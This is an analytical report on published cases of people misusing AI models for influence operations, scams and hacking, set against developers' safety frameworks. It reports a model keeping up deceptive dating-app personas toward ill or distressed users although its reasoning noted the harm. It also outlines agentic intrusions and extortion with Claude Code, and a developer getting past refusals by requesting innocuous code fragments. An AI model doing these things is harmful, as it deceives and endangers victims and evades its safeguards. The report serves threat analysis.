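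Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI placed in Category 5. In an internal report, its operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera as an independence leader, while many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

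People could have carried out every step of that deception without a language model. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. But some of the fakes spread. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. 24 Chasa reported the government issued a denial. In Ecuador, the group faked audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

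OpenAI could not confirm everything in the internal reports, and the operators sometimes claimed other people's work as their own. Even so, Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes the company as judging that Dark Clark had broken through further than any operation it had disrupted in the previous two years.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", relied much more on AI for its content. Its operators invented seven American or other Western journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm working for hire but could not identify one.

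The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. Standards of review also varied. The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another fake author wrote in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can post without staff checking the piece first. The total of nearly 100 articles therefore somewhat overstates how often the operators fooled an editor.

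### Anthropic's and Google's cases

Anthropic's first influence case, in its March 2025 report, was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts for several clients. The service used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral.

In September 2026 Anthropic published nine more cases and rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale. The table lists those eight by rating.

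| Operation | What the operators made with Claude | How they tried to reach people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts praising a minister or attacking the opposition | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites, with X accounts to match and over 250 more to comment | 2 |
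| Turkish technology company working in Malaysia | Voter targeting, software to run fake accounts, false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Imitation of a real activist, invented spokespeople, posts | The group's own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
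| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, plus foreign social media | 3 |
| Operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports for a sham charity, testimony for the United Nations | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged documents | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

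The ninth case involved people who wrote for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and amplified false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user, at a state-owned outlet, prepared captions and scripts for broadcast, and the material aired in at least one confirmed instance. But a Telegram post that Anthropic matched to one of Claude's texts had only about 2,000 views.

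Anthropic's ratings aren't entirely consistent. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. It kept the exiled Iranian group in Category 2, even though the group owned television and radio outlets, because the material had spread only through the network's own properties and amplifier accounts. A one-category difference between two of these cases therefore doesn't mean much.

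Google's January 2025 report described similar uses of Gemini. Influence operators used it to do research, invent personas and messages, translate, and look for ways to reach more people. Operators in Iran accounted for three quarters of this use. Google concluded that generative AI helped malicious users work faster and in greater volume but had not given them new capabilities. Google did not rate the operations' reach.

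### Did reach depend on distribution or on volume?

The French and Central African cases suggest that distribution limited the operations' influence. LKM Company, the French agency, set up its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It used Claude to rewrite real news for different countries, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences, and attributed the articles to invented reporters. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified had little observable engagement from real readers.

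The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the Central African capital, worked with an existing station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded it in 2017, according to an outside investigation that Anthropic cited. The operator chose the topics and talking points, had Claude turn them into scripts and posts, and broadcast the results daily. Claude also helped manage the station's staff. It drafted contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and a scheme for scoring employees' articles. The operation reached Category 4, two categories above the French one.

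This comparison is weaker than it looks. Category 4 requires material to have moved beyond social media, so an operation that already has a radio station starts with an advantage. Anthropic also banned the French account before the sites could build an audience, and published no listening figures for the station.

Bogus Bylines offers a fairer test because the same operators used the same model to write both articles and social media comments about the same conflict. The articles they placed in real outlets reached Category 4, while their comments stayed in Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The comments that OpenAI found typically had likes, views and replies in single or double digits, as CNA reported, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts. The French network published about 90 times as many articles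 as the Iranians placed but had a lower rating. Nobody knows how many people read the Iranian articles, but they appeared in outlets that already had readers.

There is some evidence that AI can help influence operations reach more people. Stop News had hardly any followers, but one of its videos got tens of thousands of views, probably because platforms recommend videos to people who don't follow the channel. An operator who posts thousands of items has more chances for one to spread this way. But OpenAI found no evidence that Stop News's successes led to anything further, and KJZZ reported that OpenAI's review of the October operations found that stories placed in established media reached wider audiences than fake social media accounts did.

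AI can help with distribution too, and the Iranian articles are the best example. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that AI helped the Iranians write English that read as authentic to editors. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do that a few years earlier. By contrast, he thought the Russians were trying to save themselves work and helped OpenAI catch them in the process.

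Dark Clark and the Central African radio operation may also belong to the same organisation. Anthropic linked the radio operator to Politology, which grew out of Wagner's propaganda work. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology too, but did not formally attribute the campaign to it. If both links are right, years of experience and local contacts probably explain much of the two operations' success. OpenAI thought the October operations closely resembled complex ones from before generative AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

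### Why AI persuades in experiments but rarely in these campaigns

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people can tell a researcher that they have changed their mind without acting differently.

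An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

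These results are consistent with the poor record of most influence operations, because the researchers supplied the audience. An operation's effect depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly it affects each of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot changes the mind of one in ten people who talk to it for ten minutes. A propagandist who gets 50 strangers to do so changes five minds. A radio programme that sways only one in a thousand of its 100,000 listeners changes 100.

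Most operators also used AI to generate one-line comments and batches of 50 posts, which left no room for the kind of detailed argument that worked in the 2025 experiments. Users who scrolled past such comments were barely exposed to the model's persuasive ability.

The exiled Iranian opposition group, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, came closest to the experimental setting. Its operators stole a real activist's identity. They had Claude read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who already trusted him and, as far as Anthropic knew, had no idea the account was AI-assisted. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

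Anthropic could not tell whether those conversations changed anyone's views, and its Category 2 rating doesn't measure this, since the Breakout Scale measures public spread. This is a serious gap in the evidence because the experiments give most reason for concern about personal persuasion. Its effects would also be the hardest for a developer or a social media company to measure.

### How the cases compare with what the companies feared

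The operations were largely run by the kinds of actors that Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted in 2023. States used AI, as did firms that sold influence to clients. In Bangladesh, one person used a custom program and 29 Claude accounts to supply false news that would once have required several writers. OpenAI's 2023 framework described the danger mainly in terms of how capable the model was, so it doesn't specify actors to compare with these.

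The tasks were more mundane than those expected of the "country-wide change agent" in that framework. Models mostly wrote, translated and rewrote text, much like the cheap, moderately skilled workforce that OpenAI had described at its Medium level. More surprisingly, operators also used AI for a lot of office work, including performance reviews, staff contracts, planning manuals and reports to their superiors. Some of those documents showed investigators in detail how the operation worked.

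A few operations were quite autonomous. The Bangladeshi program produced headlines and stories in fixed batches, and a second script queued videos for publication. The exiled Iranians' shared agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still chose the causes, the targets and usually the talking points.

AI mostly improved the operations' speed, volume and language. Anthropic judged that some users did work that would otherwise have needed a newsroom or a fully staffed office. Bogus Bylines is the strongest candidate for a case where AI gave an operation a new ability, if Linvill is right about how such an operation would have fared earlier.

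The documented harm was far below what OpenAI had feared at the High and Critical levels of its framework. One operation drew a reaction from a politician and some official denials, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic showed that any campaign had changed an election result or a large population's beliefs. OpenAI had already dropped persuasion from its framework before it found that operation, which did most of its damage through old-fashioned impersonation. These cases leave the fear of a highly persuasive model largely untested, because hardly any of the operators used one on people who were willing to listen.

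## How have fraudsters used AI?

Fraudsters have mostly used AI to run familiar scams faster and in more languages. OpenAI and Anthropic found them using it at nearly every stage of a scam, from choosing victims to inventing a final fee to charge them. In the most automated case, a network of dating apps in 2026, a model held most of the conversations with victims. The developers couldn't verify how much money any of these scams took, so it is hard to say whether the safety frameworks were right to leave fraud out.

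### From the first advert to the last fee

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three steps. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" stirs up an emotion such as love or panic, and the "sting" takes the money. Jack Stubbs, one of the investigators, said in OpenAI's *AI Detective Series* that his team had found AI involved at every step. Scammers also have to choose their victims beforehand and hide the money afterwards.

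Some fraudsters targeted particular groups or profiled individual victims. One network that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and made contact by replying to their posts about golf. The people running a Nigerian investment scam asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through social media ads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the most elaborate example, in which a user of a Russian-language hacking forum had Claude sort data stolen from infected computers, classify the websites each victim visited and rank the victim's interests.

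When first contacting victims, fraudsters used AI mainly for translation. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a task scam, in which victims pay to unlock money they have supposedly earned from trivial jobs. The operators, probably in Cambodia, sent text messages to random British phones, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. They offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, though some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. ChatGPT translated their conversations between Chinese and several other languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. But the introductory messages on WhatsApp and Telegram apparently didn't come from OpenAI's models, as the scammers could send every victim the same text and had little need for AI.

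Scammers had to be more inventive to build trust. In another Cambodian operation, which OpenAI described in October 2025, anyone who joined a WhatsApp group saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had prepared the entire conversation in Chinese and translated it all at once.

"False Witness", one of the cases OpenAI published in February 2026, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. Its operators posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the losses. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards, as well as confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. They then demanded deposits, consultation fees or a 15 percent "service fee" up front. But they used ChatGPT most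 often to translate messages, sometimes asking for the style of a lawyer.

Another February case, "Date Bait", automated more of the work. The network aimed ads for an escort service called "Klub Romantis" at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, offered a choice of women and relationships, and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages took over. A "mentor" pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. ChatGPT also generated daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each target, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI's caption gives this as $12,000, but it was worth closer to $1,200. Once a victim had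 paid all he could, the scammers blocked him.

OpenAI published much less about what scammers did with the money. Victims paid by bank transfer, digital wallet or cryptocurrency, and some scam centres used ChatGPT to manage their accounts, but neither fact shows that AI helped launder the money. A developer can't see transfers between banks or wallets, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that scammers don't use AI to launder money.

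### Scam centres and their paperwork

Many of the requests that scam centres made to ChatGPT concerned office work. One centre, probably in Myanmar, used the model to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its finances. In "Date Bait", ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) gives the fullest account of such a workplace. The network, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp, probably operated in or around Poipet, Cambodia. It ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often mixed them. For example, an operator might build trust through a dating profile and then propose an investment in gold. Users also kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some conversations referred to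 detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but some of the people typing the messages may themselves have been trafficked.

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily to save effort and work at a larger scale. Most were adding it to methods they already used. OpenAI later judged that how a scam reached people contributed significantly to its success, however much AI it used. Influence operations showed much the same pattern.

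There is little reliable evidence of how much victims lost. OpenAI thought "Date Bait" was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the scammers' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. The messages in "False Witness" and the Poipet case mentioned individual losses in the thousands. OpenAI couldn't verify any of these sums. But there is outside evidence that some of the scams reached real people. The FBI issued a public warning about "False Witness", and "employees" in "Wrong Number" demanded refunds.

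### How many people check for scams?

Potential victims also use ChatGPT to check for scams. OpenAI's September 2025 newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* put the number of these messages at around 15 million a month. Stubbs estimated that three people used ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. A few weeks later, OpenAI's threat report said people used ChatGPT to check for scams "up to three times" more often than to carry them out.

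OpenAI didn't specify whether both sides of that ratio count messages. If they do, scammers were sending ChatGPT at least 5 million a month. The ratio doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables, because a check usually protects one person, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of phones. OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises, and much scam use is hard to recognise because it is ordinary translation.

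### North Korean workers and services for criminals

In August 2025, Anthropic described a North Korean scheme that defrauded employers. Workers got remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and sent their wages to the regime. They used Claude to invent careers, tailor CVs, prepare for interviews and pass coding tests, then to do the job once hired. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with active employment, and most of it was programming, especially of the parts of websites and apps that users see.

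Anthropic concluded that the North Korean workers couldn't write code or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. If Anthropic is right, AI removed that limit, and this is the clearest case in the fraud reports of AI giving people an ability they lacked.

I don't think the amount of code Claude wrote proves that the workers couldn't program without it, because plenty of competent programmers also let AI write their code. Anthropic saw what the workers asked for help with, and had to infer what they could do alone. Its simulated examples of their questions are better evidence. They include how to use Outlook and what a smiley meant, which are odd things for an experienced software engineer to ask. OpenAI had also reported deceptive employment schemes in June 2025.

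Anthropic's other fraud cases that August involved people selling services to criminals. A Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users offered help with romance scams in several languages and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards. Anthropic thought the shop's software would normally have needed a team of skilled developers.

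Another user launched a service that supplied synthetic identities, or made-up people for use in fraud. Anthropic's description of the techniques and impact repeats its text on the card shop word for word, apparently by mistake, so it shows little more than that the service existed and used Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic described a second card shop, run by a French-speaking hacker who was also involved in break-ins at companies.

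### GTG-15001: dating apps full of AI personas

GTG-15001 was a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. It advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic looked at two weeks in April 2026 and found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had a quota of matches and messages, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app.

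Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages as the personas over the two weeks. That is about 94 messages for each of 25,000 people, or nearly seven a day. The true average may be lower because 25,000 is a minimum, and some users probably left within minutes while others chatted for days. If a paid worker needed 30 seconds to read and answer each message, the studio would have needed about 19,700 hours of work, or some 245 people working 40 hours a week.

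The studio still needed people for things Claude couldn't do, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media. Users treated a moving face or a genuine account as proof that the app was real. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid per message, call and follow. The workers didn't have to write their own messages. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and they tapped one.

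Max Aurel, a logistics worker from Chicago, got a video call less than a minute after joining one of the apps, Romi. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* reported that the call cut off after two minutes, and the app told him to buy credits to continue. He spent $2 and deleted the app within half a day. CNA could not verify which contacts on the app were human. Anthropic found that the system also played pre-recorded video when no real person was available. NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands* reported that a caller complimented the security researcher Matthew Gore-Kormanik on his voice while his microphone was off.

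Anthropic had little reason to suspect fraud from any single conversation. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the payments nor the false advertising appeared in the chat. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character. NDTV reported that Anthropic found the network because one account was sending an unusually large number of requests a day.

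Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reported that Gore-Kormanik found several of the supposedly separate apps shared code and servers. It also reported that several stayed available for months after Anthropic discovered the network. NDTV found one of them, Kira, still on Google Play on 17 September.

Observers disagree about how serious the deception was. Ma Rui, a technology analyst, told CNA that the apps mainly encouraged people to keep chatting, unlike a scammer who takes $20,000 from somebody's retirement account. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance was more troubled because the deception was built into the product. Both points seem right to me. Anthropic published no figure for losses, and the typical payment may have been small, but users could not choose an honest version of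 the service.

### Can many small losses add up to a severe harm?

A single scam does far less harm than the frameworks' severity thresholds require, and the harm from most fraud builds up too slowly to count as immediate or irremediable under OpenAI's criteria.

Fraud arguably belongs in safety frameworks because thousands of gangs can use the same model at once, so the relevant total is what they all steal with its help. OpenAI's October 2025 report listed organised crime and scams among activities that "may result in society-scale harms". The low end of OpenAI's severity bar, $200 billion, equals 20 million people losing $10,000 each, which is conceivable over several years and many countries. A retired person who loses their savings may also never recover them.

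Small payments are much less likely to add up to $200 billion of damage in a year. If all 25,000 people on the dating apps had spent $2, as Aurel did, the studio would have taken $50,000 in two weeks, or $1.3 million a year. Reaching $200 billion would take about 150,000 networks of that size.

Only the losses that AI adds should count, since people ran these scams before chatbots existed. As a hypothetical example, if fraud costs victims $100 billion a year and AI is responsible for a tenth of that, the losses due to AI would reach $200 billion in 20 years. If AI is responsible for half, they would reach that total in four years. Neither developer has published an estimate of AI's share. Official totals don't show it either, because they cover scams with and without AI, as do the romance-scam losses in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

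Even if the total harm were large enough, a capability threshold would be an awkward way to deal with fraud. Most of the scammers needed a model that could translate and write a friendly message, and no developer can remove those abilities without ruining the product. Monitoring accounts and working with banks and messaging services will probably do more to reduce it. But developers could usefully test before release whether a model keeps up a romantic deception, like those on the dating apps, after a user reveals that they are ill or in distress. I think cumulative harm is a good reason to measure fraud and run tests like this one, but so far a weak reason to give fraud a capability threshold, as biological weapons have.

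### Fraud on the five points

Most of the fraudsters were already committing fraud before they used AI, including organised gangs and North Korea's government. Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018 that AI would let more people carry out attacks. The bots and card shops sold as services fit that forecast, although the reports don't show how many customers were new to crime.

The tasks were more mundane than those in the frameworks' severe scenarios and close to OpenAI's 2023 description of Medium risk. The AI's independence was more advanced than the tasks. AI held conversations as thousands of personas without a person writing each reply, which went beyond helping a human scammer.

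AI helped most scammers work faster and write fluently in languages they didn't speak. The North Korean workers probably gained a new ability, though Anthropic had to infer this from their questions. Each documented harm was far below the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, but no developer has measured the total harm.

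## How did hackers use AI up to autumn 2025?

Until mid-2025, hackers seemed to use AI much as most fraudsters did, to save time on research, translation and routine work. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all concluded that their models had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. In August 2025 Anthropic published a more serious case, in which one person used an AI agent to steal data from several organisations and extort them. In November Google reported malware (malicious software) that queried a language model while it ran, though half of the examples were still experiments.

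### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe a break-in as a series of stages. The American defence company Lockheed Martin devised a well-known seven-stage version, the Cyberattack Chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), matches these stages with real attempts by hackers to use AI. The right-hand column includes some of the paper's examples.

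| Stage | What the attacker does | What hackers asked AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target's staff, systems and weak points | Research on published software flaws and on an organisation's personnel |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malware or a deceptive message | Help with scripts; fake company profiles |
| Delivery | Gets the malware or message to the target, often by email | More persuasive fraudulent business emails |
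| Exploitation | Uses a flaw or a stolen password to get in | Research on flaws in routers and other equipment |
| Installation | Plants software that keeps the way in open | Help with add-ons for email programs |
| Command and control | Directs the planted software from outside | Code for reading a computer's records remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | Finding sensitive documents in a large collection; automating theft from hacked email accounts |

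The first computer attackers break into is rarely the one they want, so they usually collect more passwords and move from machine to machine (lateral movement). The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", or goals, such as gaining access and taking data out.

### Five state-linked groups in February 2024

The first public cases appeared in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's companion post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). The companies described five groups and closed their accounts.

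Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, researched satellite communications and radar imaging and asked for help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for experts on the country's nuclear programme, read about known software flaws and drafted text that was probably for phishing. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The group also sought help with code and with hiding malware.

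The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, wrote and corrected scripts, and translated messages. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and well-known people. When the group asked for code that appeared to have a malicious purpose, the model refused.

OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking, as its testers had found before GPT-4's release. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring, and compared AI to other productivity tools. So the forecast in the *GPT-4 System Card* held up well in its first year.

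This was a limited test, though, because Microsoft found the activity by watching infrastructure it already associated with these groups, then passed the information to OpenAI. A group that separated its ChatGPT account from its hacking more carefully would probably have escaped notice.

### Productivity gains, but no new capabilities

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered many more groups. They came from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries, and used Gemini in every phase of an attack, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable and patient group, usually one working for a state.) Iranian groups used Gemini the most. They used it to research defence organisations and software flaws and to write campaign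 material, according to International Business Times' *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*.

Google concluded that Gemini made hackers, like influence operators, more productive without giving them new capabilities. A hacker who asked Gemini one coding question at each stage of an attack would count as using it in every phase, so that description sounds more alarming than the actual use was.

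OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the next month about accounts potentially linked to two North Korean groups. The users asked for help with phishing messages, ways to target cryptocurrency investors, and code for guessing passwords to remote computers. OpenAI found that the model either refused or gave them nothing new. The users also pasted in code containing the addresses of malware that security companies didn't yet know about. OpenAI shared the addresses, and several security products now detect the malware.

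In October 2025 OpenAI described three more operations:

- A Russian-speaking developer, apparently affiliated with criminal groups, worked on malware for controlling computers remotely and stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.
- Korean-speaking users worked on malware and phishing emails, with each account devoted to a narrow task. Their activity resembled a known campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign.
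- Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails in several languages and improved their hacking tools. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead.

OpenAI considered the Chinese-speaking group technically competent but unsophisticated. Although its members discussed encryption in detail with ChatGPT, they protected their own traffic with a simple key that never changed. They polished the tone of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

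In its summary of the quarter, OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". It found no case in which they gained a new offensive capability from its models.

These conclusions depend on what counts as new. OpenAI compared its models' answers with publicly available information. By that test, a model adds nothing if a public manual explains the same technique, even if the person asking could not have followed it. Anthropic paid more attention to what each user seemed able to do alone. The two companies could therefore judge the same malware differently, and their disagreement in 2025 may partly reflect their different tests.

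None of these reports estimated how much time anyone saved, so it is impossible to tell whether ordinary use had reached the twofold time saving that OpenAI gave in 2023 as an example of Medium risk.

### Which stages would AI make cheaper?

Like Brundage and colleagues in 2018, the Google DeepMind team thought the main danger was that AI would reduce the effort and expertise attacks require. Advanced attacks have been rare partly because some stages take months of expert work.

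How much time AI saves hackers depends heavily on which stage of an attack it speeds up. In an invented example, an attack takes a small team 100 hours, including 70 to find a way in and 10 to write emails. If AI halves the time for the emails, the total falls to 95 hours, and the team can attack 21 targets in 2,000 hours instead of 20. If AI instead halves the time for the bottleneck, finding a way in, the total falls to 65 hours and the team can attack about 30.

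Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, to find the bottlenecks attackers face. They combined these records with Google's files on actual break-ins and a public database of major incidents. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that knock a website offline, favouring those that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. They used the break-in records and a survey of experts to estimate the resources attackers needed for each stage.

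The team also proposed tracking these costs much as statisticians track inflation, by pricing the same basket of typical attacks each time a more capable model appears. A model that scored well on a hacking test but left the price of the basket unchanged would be less worrying than its score suggested.

The researchers tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company. The model solved 11: six of the ten simplest, four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often left out stages where AI showed considerable potential, such as reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network.

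The 12,000 records are a good guide to what hackers wanted from AI, but they only cover attempts and don't show how often AI helped. Some requests were barely technical, including one for publicity campaign ideas. Hackers tend to ask for what they expect a model to do well, so the records are better evidence of where attackers already used AI than of which bottleneck it would remove first.

### GTG-2002: one person and at least 17 organisations

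In August 2025, two months before OpenAI wrote about old playbooks, Anthropic published a case in which an AI agent did much of the hacking. A criminal it tracked as GTG-2002 had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations within about a month. The organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

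Claude Code helped at nearly every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins, it identified the most important servers, collected passwords and advised on how to move from one machine to others on the network. It wrote malware and revised it when security software detected an earlier version. It then extracted and organised the stolen files, which included patient records, bank details and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents.

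The criminal threatened to publish this material instead of encrypting the victims' computers. Claude analysed each organisation's finances to suggest a ransom, then wrote a ransom note with details about the victim and a deadline. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. It also drew up alternatives in case the victim didn't pay, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

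Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. But the criminal had also given it a file describing his preferred methods and how to rank targets, and writing such a file takes a good deal of hacking knowledge. Anthropic said that the attacks would have been harder and slower to carry out by hand, which is a claim about speed and scale. The case is strong evidence that one skilled person could do a team's work, but only weak evidence that a beginner could.

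GTG-2002's campaign came close to the fully automated, opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations described in Google's first safety framework. GTG-2002 chose targets from whatever its scans found. However, a person still directed the campaign, and Anthropic did not say how well the victims were protected.

Even if all 17 organisations had each paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, far below the severity threshold in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic didn't report whether anyone paid. Exposing patients' records can also do serious harm that ransom payments don't measure.

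### Ransomware from a seller with basic skills

A better candidate for someone gaining a new ability from AI is GTG-5004, a British seller of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged the software capable but thought its maker couldn't have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude.

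Anthropic had to infer the person's own skills from the help he asked for, as it did with the North Korean remote workers. It published no figures for sales or victims. Buyers would also still have needed a way into a victim's network, since ransomware runs near the end of an attack. A person with apparently limited skills could produce a working criminal tool, which is a large part of what companies feared about amateurs, but the case doesn't show that amateurs then used it in serious attacks.

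Anthropic's other hacking cases that month involved more experienced people. A Chinese group spent nine months using Claude to attack Vietnamese targets. It used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK framework and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies and government databases. This may have been the most damaging operation in the report, but the group was already skilled, and nobody can tell how much AI contributed to its success.

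A Russian-speaking malware developer also knew his subject well but relied on Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating them. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, so the malware may already have been in use.

In another case, North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending any prompts. Their campaign, which tricks software developers with fake job interviews, continued without Claude. According to outside researchers, it went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

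### Malware that queries a model while it runs

All the malware described so far was finished before it reached a victim. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described programs that used a language model during the attack. Google marked each one as experimental or "observed in operations".

| Malware | What it uses a model for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | Writing commands that gather documents and information about the computer | In operations, against Ukraine |
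| QuietVault | Searching an infected computer for more passwords and keys, with AI tools already installed there | In operations |
| PromptFlux | Rewriting the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Writing code to search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |

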